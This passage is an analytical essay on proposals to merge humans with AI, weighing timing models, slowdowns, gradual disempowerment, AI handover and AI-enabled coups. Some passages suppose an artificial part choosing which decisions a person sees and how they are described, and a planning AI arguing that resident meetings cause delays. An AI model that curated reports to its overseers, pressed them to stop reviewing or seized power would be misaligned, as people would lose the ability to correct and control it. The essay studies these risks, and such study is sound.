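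Now suppose the brain stays whole and the artificial part grows, doubling the capacity of the combined system at each step. After twenty doublings, the brain provides about one millionth of the total capacity. If the first connection came in 2035 and Kurzweil's millionfold expansion in 2045, capacity would double every six months. The last column shows how much of a day's thinking the brain would do if the work were divided in proportion to capacity.

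| Doublings | Biological share | Brain's part of a 24-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 24 hours |
| 1 | 50% | 12 hours |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | 0.78% | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 0.1% | 84 seconds |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.08 seconds |

If both parts do the same kind of thinking, and including the brain wastes 1% of the system's capacity on waiting and translation, then the human contribution, as a share of that capacity, is

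C = biological share − 1%

This is still positive after six doublings, when the share is 1.6%. After the seventh, three and a half years in, the system would do better without the brain. Cutting the waste a thousandfold would delay that point by only ten doublings, or five years. The formula leaves out anything only the brain can supply, such as what the person wants, which could remain valuable however small the share.

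Control doesn't have to shrink with the brain's share of the system. If each part had a say in proportion to its size, the artificial part could outvote the brain from the second doubling onwards. But if the brain had the final say, it might keep control through all twenty doublings, as a captain steers a ship thousands of times heavier than he is. To do that, it would need reports it could understand. If the number of decisions grew with the system while the brain reviewed as many as before, after ten doublings it would see only one in a thousand. The artificial part would probably choose which decisions the brain saw and how to describe them, so the person would have lost control even if the brain still had the final say.

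Whether identity survives is the hardest to determine. The brain is still there after the system has doubled in size twenty times, so on the theory that people are their brains, the person is alive. On the psychological theory, no single step seems to end the person's existence, since half of each new system is the previous system. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider asks about someone who keeps adding chips, "At what point will you even be you?" Parfit would say there need not be such a point.

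Kurzweil would reject the calculation because it counts only the biological part as human. If the artificial part is also part of the person, the person's share is 100% throughout. An addition might be part of the person if it grew slowly out of their own memories and habits and reached into every part of the brain, which Scott Alexander thinks a real merge requires.

The argument is much less convincing if a company connects every customer to the same AI. After twenty doublings, two customers would have nearly everything in common except their original brains. By the patternists' standard, they would be almost the same person, and that person would consist mostly of the company's AI.

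### Agar, Hughes and the alien mind

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar thinks people should refuse radical enhancement even if they would survive it. James Hughes, one of four enhancement supporters Agar criticized in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, summarizes Agar's case in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). Agar holds that people's values depend on what kind of being they are, so people have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would make them something else. He also expects radically enhanced beings to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even kind ones, he argues, would threaten other people's autonomy, because those people would live under the rule of a power they couldn't understand, even if it looked after them.

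Hughes now thinks this argument holds for superintelligent machines but not for enhanced people. It depends on a sharp break between humans and their successors, and he sees no such break in the history of enhancement, from fire and eyeglasses to vaccines and cochlear implants. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. People are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. Superintelligent machines, by contrast, he writes, are arriving all at once, serve profit, and are opaque even to their makers. He wants a "conservative immigration policy" for them, under which they could earn legal status as they earned trust.

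Agar had already answered the point about gradual change in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, where he observes that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. He is right that a change can be unacceptable even if it happens slowly. But dementia is bad because of what it takes away, and the treatments Hughes lists restore abilities or protect health. These treatments are good evidence that modest enhancement leaves people recognizably human, but very little evidence about a millionfold increase.

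Kurzweil's schedule is also too fast to be gradual in the way Hughes needs. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first patient to a pivotal trial, enough time for five doublings on Kurzweil's schedule. A person would have changed five times while regulators were still studying the first version.

Merging also makes it harder to separate enhanced people from machine minds, as Hughes does, because Kurzweil wants to add AI to people. If that AI is as opaque as Hughes fears, attaching it to a human brain won't make it easier to understand. His immigration officers would also have to decide how to treat someone who already had a passport but was only one part in a million human.

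## Plans to merge as a way through the singularity

In Kurzweil's timetable, human-level AI arrives 16 years before people can fully merge with it. Vie McCoy thinks people should not let AI get that far ahead of them. McCoy resigned as a researcher at OpenAI on 4 December 2026 to work on coevolution, a plan to make people more intelligent at the same time as AI.

McCoy left for fear of permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to steer their own future, which need not involve physical harm. People in the field often quote p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. McCoy suggested thinking about p(zoo), the probability that machines end up keeping people as a zoo keeps animals. As *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out, humanity might even prosper in such a future, but it would no longer govern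 itself.

### Three proposals

McCoy is most worried about recursive self-improvement, the loop of AI building better AI that Good predicted in 1965. Huffman's *Coevolution* (2026) quotes McCoy as saying that the field isn't ready for this and that voluntary slowdowns are not enough. McCoy wants developers to pace their most advanced models while people use neurotechnology to become smarter. They could then make "a more educated decision" about whether AI should improve itself. Today's AI would help develop this neurotechnology. A Bengali news report, *মানুষের বুদ্ধি বাড়ানোর মিশনে নেমে ওপেনএআই ছাড়লেন গবেষক* (2026), gives Neuralink's implant as an example of what McCoy has in mind.

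Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued for a closer union with machines in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*. He compares AI to writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so follow much longer chains of reasoning. He expects everyone to have the equivalent of a ten-person company of AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without several technological breakthroughs, including a faster "fusion of man and machine".

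Ball focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that might one day read brain activity through the skin. A device could pick up the connections in the mind of someone with a half-formed idea for an essay and pass them to an AI, which would write the essay in seconds. But he says a better user interface might be all people need.

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose an ordinary human-AI team whose job is AI research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they want developers to build AI that is good at doing this research with people. The partners would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and each would make the other more capable. They call the result "co-superintelligence", in which AI gives people abilities well beyond their present ones. They reason that AI became good at programming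 because companies trained it for that, so it could become good at collaboration if companies measured and trained that too.

| | Coevolution | Ball's fusion | Co-superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of merge | Neurotechnology that raises intelligence | Mainly wearable devices | Human-AI teams in AI research |
| What people are for | Deciding whether AI should improve itself | Directing large numbers of AI workers | Steering the research |
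| Does AI have to slow down? | Yes | No | No |
| What exists already | Implants that help paralysed people | Headsets, and headbands that detect tiredness | AI research assistants |

### Whether a merge would come in time

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider raised the problem of timing in the 1960 paper that made the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" famous. He predicted that people and computers would think in close partnership, but only for an interim period, because he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered uniquely human. He cited an estimate that machines would not do much important military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

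His calculation works for any merge:

U = E − M

The merge helps people compete for U = E − M years, where M is the number of years until the merge is ready and E is the number of years until AI alone outperforms human-AI teams. Licklider's figures were E = 20 and M = 5, which gives U = 15. If U is negative, the merge arrives after people have stopped adding anything to what AI can do alone.

*Cyborg periods*, a 2023 post by Jan Kulveit and others at the ACS research group, implies a different E for every field. At the time, it put chess and Go in the AI period, programming and financial trading in the cyborg period, and running large organizations in the human period. A merge might therefore come too late for mathematics but still be in time for diplomacy.

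But the fields affect one another. If AI research no longer needs people, AI may improve faster at everything else, which would shorten the time people can contribute in other fields. Anyone planning for people to stay useful as managers or diplomats has to allow for this. *Cyborg periods* suggests that the world would be safer if AI learned to help people coordinate before it automated the means of gaining power, or helped with alignment research before it took over AI research in general.

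Co-superintelligence does best on M because people can begin at once. Its difficulty is E. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster wrote that there was "still time left" before AI surpassed people in AI research, but they did not estimate how much. Events in mathematics since then suggest that the time left may be short.

They also expect AI to surpass people on every measurable task in the long run, yet they envision a world in which people are "always a necessary" part of every kind of decision. These claims seem incompatible if "necessary" refers to skill. They offer no experiment to support their claim that working with people is the fastest route to superintelligence. They point to past breakthroughs that took human researchers a great deal of effort, which shows that AI could speed up those researchers, but not that people would speed up a more capable AI.

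A more modest version of their plan makes sense. Researchers don't have to stay useful forever if they can first finish a particular job. For example, they could work out how to make the next generation of AI trustworthy and leave later generations to build on that. *Cyborg periods* similarly argues that the years of teamwork may be pivotal even if they are few, because people will have more power than before and a better idea of what advanced AI is like. The risk is that training AI to be a good research partner also teaches it to do research alone.

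Ball's devices could be on sale within years, but they would still be limited by how fast the brain works. A person with 1,000 AI workers and an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds a day for each of them. A headband might make that time more productive but can't add to it. Ball also hopes that brain monitoring will give AI access to tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but can't put into words. That would be a real human contribution, but AI would no longer need the person once it had learned the knowledge. Ball admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace, and argues only that they may lose their primacy if they don't try.

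Coevolution has by far the largest M. Nobody has yet made a healthy person more intelligent with an implant, and even Neuralink's medical implant is only now reaching a pivotal trial.

One reply is that implants could improve recursively too. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which everyone at Neuralink gets an implant that makes them better at designing implants, so each generation of implants helps them design a better one. Suppose the first generation takes five years and each generation makes the engineers 20% faster. Ten generations would take about 25 years and leave the engineers six times as fast as they are now. If two of the five years are spent monitoring patients, which faster engineers can't shorten, ten generations would take 35 years. Developers can replace an AI model within months and update every copy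 at once, so the implant loop would have to start long before the AI loop to stay ahead of it.

### Slowing AI down, and rivals who don't

These figures explain why McCoy's plan needs AI to slow down. Suppose AI alone would overtake human-AI teams in most important fields in three years, and neurotechnology that makes people much smarter is 15 years away. U is then −12. If AI progresses at a fraction f of its present speed, the formula becomes

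U = E/f − M

If E is 3 years and M is 15, U is positive only when f is below one-fifth. At a tenth of the present speed, people would have 30 years before AI overtook them and could use the merge for 15 of them. If today's AI halved the time needed to develop the neurotechnology, as McCoy hopes it will help to do, f would only have to be below two-fifths. These numbers are invented, but the plan would need a drastic slowdown under any forecast that puts superintelligence years away and brain enhancement decades away.

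The enhancement itself would not give people much extra time. If AI's ability doubled every year, a device that doubled people's ability would keep them competitive for one more year. If AI progressed at a fifth of that speed, the device would keep them competitive for five more years. To keep up indefinitely, people would need either a series of upgrades or a slowdown that never ended.

McCoy can fairly answer that people don't need to compete forever, only to be wise enough to decide once whether and how to let AI improve itself. But companies may not be hurrying because they lack intelligence. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement. *He Helped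 Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that he believes the race is putting humanity at risk. More intelligent executives might race just as hard if they feared losing to one another, though more intelligent negotiators might find an agreement that current ones have missed.

If a company with a six-month lead stops and its rivals don't, a rival reaches the same level six months later. Progress then continues as it would have, except that the more cautious company no longer leads. The pause delays progress by only half a year, and coevolution in the example above needs more than a decade. A commenter on Huffman's post complained that people with such plans never mention other countries and want to stop progress only in the United States. That is unfair to McCoy, who was writing about the whole field, but a slowdown in one country would fail in the same way as a slowdown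 in one company.

Governments would have to impose any slowdown that binds everyone, and Altman too has said that they will need to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. Ball thought in 2024 that this would be almost impossible to enforce. Anyone can copy software for free, so Hyperdimensional describes hard limits as a commitment to use violence anywhere in the world to police its distribution. Ball's other options were to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all. His objection is weaker for training than for copying, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but he is right that enforcement would still require extraordinary surveillance.

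If governments did manage a pause, they would have solved the hardest part of the problem without neurotechnology. Enhancement could then help people use the pause well, and might eventually let them end it safely. But enhancement can't bring about the pause, because it isn't ready. Enhancement would also make AI researchers smarter, so if the agreement broke down, AI might advance faster than before.

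### Would joining one team prevent a conflict?

Altman gave a different reason for merging in 2017, arguing that people and AI will fight for dominance unless they become one team. By that reasoning, a merge that prevented that fight would be worthwhile even if it didn't improve human skills.

Incompatible aims cause conflicts, and belonging to one species doesn't prevent those conflicts. All people alive today belong to one species and still fight wars, whereas people and dogs get along fairly well. Whether an AI tries to dominate depends on what its developers trained it to pursue and what it learned by accident, and connecting it to a brain changes neither.

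Altman wanted a team whose members all care about one another, and people's safety would come entirely from that caring. If developers can make an AI that cares about people, people don't have to merge with it to be safe from it. Without that caring, a merge gives an AI with other aims direct access to human brains.

A supporter could answer that a merged AI would have a selfish reason to protect its human half, as a person looks after their liver. That would be true only while the AI couldn't function without the brain. Its designers would have to deliberately keep it dependent, and once the brain slowed it down, it would perform worse than competitors' AIs that didn't need a brain.

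The argument also leaves out those competitors. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from an American policy institute, interprets Altman's "one team" as including all humans and all machines from then on. If a million people merged tomorrow, any company could still run AI with no human part. Merged people could defend themselves against such AIs only by being at least as capable. If the human part no longer adds anything, merged people would be the weaker side in the war Altman wanted them to avoid. So the conflict argument holds only if the merge comes in time and merged people then stay ahead.

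FAI also draws on science fiction for the idea that merging could reduce the number of people, as in a Greg Egan story where two lovers become one being. Stories are not evidence of what will happen, but this one shows that "merging" is ambiguous. It could mean forming a team whose members care about one another, which requires more than one member, or it could mean becoming a single being.

Merging might also create a new conflict, with people who haven't merged. Altman's two species would become at least three groups: unmerged people, merged people and AIs. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that AI utopians have not thought about how the change from a human-run to an AI-run world would happen. Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want digital beings to take over. That figure is rhetorical, not a survey result, but most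 people probably would object.

### People as the source of aims

Chess is the critics' best precedent, but supporters of merging have a good reply. The rules of chess fix the goal, so the person in a human-computer team can contribute only skill and is useless once that skill no longer helps. Outside games, somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and people could keep doing that even if they added no skill.

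This changes how to calculate the human contribution. Suppose the value of a result is

V = s × a

where s is how well the team carries out its goal and a is how well the goal matches what people want, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In chess, a is always 1. Now imagine an AI that plans a town. It builds almost perfectly, so s is 0.99, but it has to guess what the residents want, and its guess scores 0.6. Working alone it achieves 0.59. If the residents tell it what they want and raise a to 0.9, the result is 0.89. Their contribution is 0.30, though none of them can lay a brick or read a plan.

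A commenter on *Cyborg periods* noticed the same thing while proposing a test for when a field enters the AI period. In the test, somebody has $1,000 to divide between human labour and AI for a project. In the cyborg period, the best division includes both, even if the price of one rises tenfold. In the AI period, spending even one dollar on human labour makes the result worse. But the commenter added that people who tell a well-aligned AI what they prefer would still be very valuable, and wasn't sure which period that belonged to.

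The reply to the chess comparison is therefore sound, but it is a weaker argument for merging than supporters might hope. The residents can use a meeting or an election to tell the AI what they want. They don't need implants for that, let alone to become one agent with the planner.

The residents' contribution can also shrink. Ball suggests that an AI with enough brain data might express a person's desires better than the person can. If the planning AI learned to guess the residents' wishes with a score of 0.89, asking them would add only 0.01. They would then contribute almost no information but would still have the authority to decide, since it is their town. However, the AI could reasonably point out that its guesses were nearly always right and that meetings cause delays.

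People's aims can be terrible, too. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, tentatively argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. If so, an AI that obeyed one person perfectly could be more dangerous than one with its own aims. This possibility is a reason to ask whose aims a merged system would serve, since "people" in the town example meant all the residents, not just the mayor.

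### Whether people would keep control

Someone who supplies the aims at first can lose control of them within ten years. Kulveit, whose ideas were behind most of *Cyborg periods*, later studied how this could happen to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover.

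People control these institutions partly through deliberate means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. As The Intellectualist explains, businesses depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on people to take part in public life. When machines can do the work, people lose this bargaining power, and their votes and purchases may also count for less. Automated information systems could also shape what people want, leading them to use their remaining influence to ask for whatever the system already provides.

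Humans could gradually lose control to AI without making a mistake at any step. A city council could hand AI a fifth of its remaining decisions each year, always choosing ones that AI makes better. After ten years, the council would make about 11% of the decisions it used to, without ever having voted to give up control.

Similar warnings reached a wider public in October 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, describes CBS News interviews with people who fear that users are gradually ceding their decisions to AI. Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace, named gradual disempowerment as his top concern. He added that many people feel powerless because solving the problem would take great effort from all of society. Landymore's examples include workers mocked as "meat proxies" for a chatbot and an AI-planned hiking trip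 that left people stranded on a dangerous mountain.

The hikers are a poor example of disempowerment, because people learn to ignore bad advice, and the hikers could leave the AI at home next time. Advice that is nearly always good is a harder case, because then nobody has a reason to keep practising or to insist on deciding for themselves.

Merging could protect people for a while. A merged worker whose brain still adds something would keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect other workers to lose. But once the brain adds nothing, an employer who hires that worker is paying only for the AI. As in the council's story, the artificial part could also take over decisions one by one, each time because it decides better, until the person mostly watches.

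People often delegate without losing control. Someone who hires an accountant can check a few figures, ask another accountant and switch to a new one. A merged person would similarly need to be able to notice when the AI serves them badly and manage without it if necessary. But a person who has relied on an artificial part for years may be unable to do either, and disconnecting it could feel like brain damage.

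Some of the people building AI no longer expect humans to keep control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who said that permanent rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative after superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denies that he or the company supports it. Williams doubts him, and reports that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. The estimate is one writer's impression, but it does mean that not everyone in the industry is trying to prevent the p(zoo) outcome.

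### When the team itself is the danger

Soundar and alkjash warned in December 2026 that closely integrated human-AI teams will probably become dangerous before AI alone does. Most discussion of such teams assumes instead that keeping a person involved makes AI safer. But if people and AIs have different strengths, a team could be capable of serious harm before the AI is capable of it alone. Soundar and alkjash think too few people are working on this threat.

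They also argue that existing safety measures, which developers made for standalone AI systems, would not be enough. A company can test and restrict its model, but it doesn't test the person who works with it, so a safe model can still be dangerous when combined with an ill-intentioned person.

Their evidence is thin because it relies on the Riemann proof, where the value of the human's contribution is uncertain. But their argument follows the same logic as the case for merging. Anyone who believes that merged people will outperform AI has to accept that some of them will use this advantage badly.

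The warning is especially awkward for coevolution. Soundar and alkjash point out that teams could keep getting more capable during a pause in AI research, as more people adopt AI and the interfaces improve. McCoy wants to slow AI while improving people and their links to it. A government enforcing such a pause would have to monitor the teams as well as the models, and restricting what people may do with their own brains is much more delicate than restricting what companies may train.

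### Who would get it, and who could refuse

People will not all merge on the same day. If a merged system's capacity doubled every six months, as on Kurzweil's schedule, a group with a two-year head start would have 16 times the capacity of those who merged later. Latecomers might never close the gap, because the leaders could use their advantage to get the next upgrade first.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes where such an advantage could lead. A small group that controls a superhuman AI could use it to seize power, a risk the paper considers about as important as an AI seizing power for itself. The argument doesn't require anyone to merge, but if only a few people could merge, they would form such a group, with better access to the AI than anyone else. Agar warned of a similar danger, a hostile overclass of enhanced people. Hughes counts on democratic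 enhancement to prevent one, but whether that works depends on who controls the supply of enhancements.

For now, private companies would supply the technology. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was joining the first funding round of the brain-interface company that Altman co-founded. It presents the technology as a way for "anyone" to interact with AI, which could become true if prices are low. But OpenAI would be selling the AI that people are trying to keep up with while owning part of a company that sells a way to keep up. Customers would also find it harder to switch suppliers than to switch phones, especially after surgery or years of adapting to one system.

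Others expect most people to give in. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, D. Scott Phoenix told the audience of his 2026 TED talk that a colleague would get a brain chip before they did. He said they would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, but "eventually, you won't".

Ball makes almost the same forecast, but it is his greatest worry. He considers merging a personal decision, and hopes people can opt out for medical, family or religious reasons. He doubts markets will allow them to, because those who merge will outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". Although he is deeply sceptical of regulation, he concludes that governments will probably have to protect people who refuse. He also wants stronger legal protection for data about what goes on in someone's mind, and asks how courts should handle subpoenas and warrants for it.

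Some protections for people who don't merge could be fairly ordinary. The law could forbid employers to require an implant, and public offices could keep serving people without one. It would be harder to protect an unmerged person's chance of winning a job against a merged competitor, and a country that tried might fall behind one that didn't.

But the pressure to merge might not last. Merged people can outcompete others only while the combination of person and AI is worth more than AI alone. Once AI does better by itself, employers will choose it over both merged and unmerged applicants. Someone who merged just before that point would have had a permanent operation for a few years' advantage, and might reasonably regret it.

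Refusing the neurotechnology has more serious consequences under McCoy's plan, because enhanced people would make the decision about self-improving AI and those who refused would have to live with the outcome. They could keep a vote, but the people framing the question would be much cleverer than they were. McCoy doesn't want humanity to be in that position with machines.
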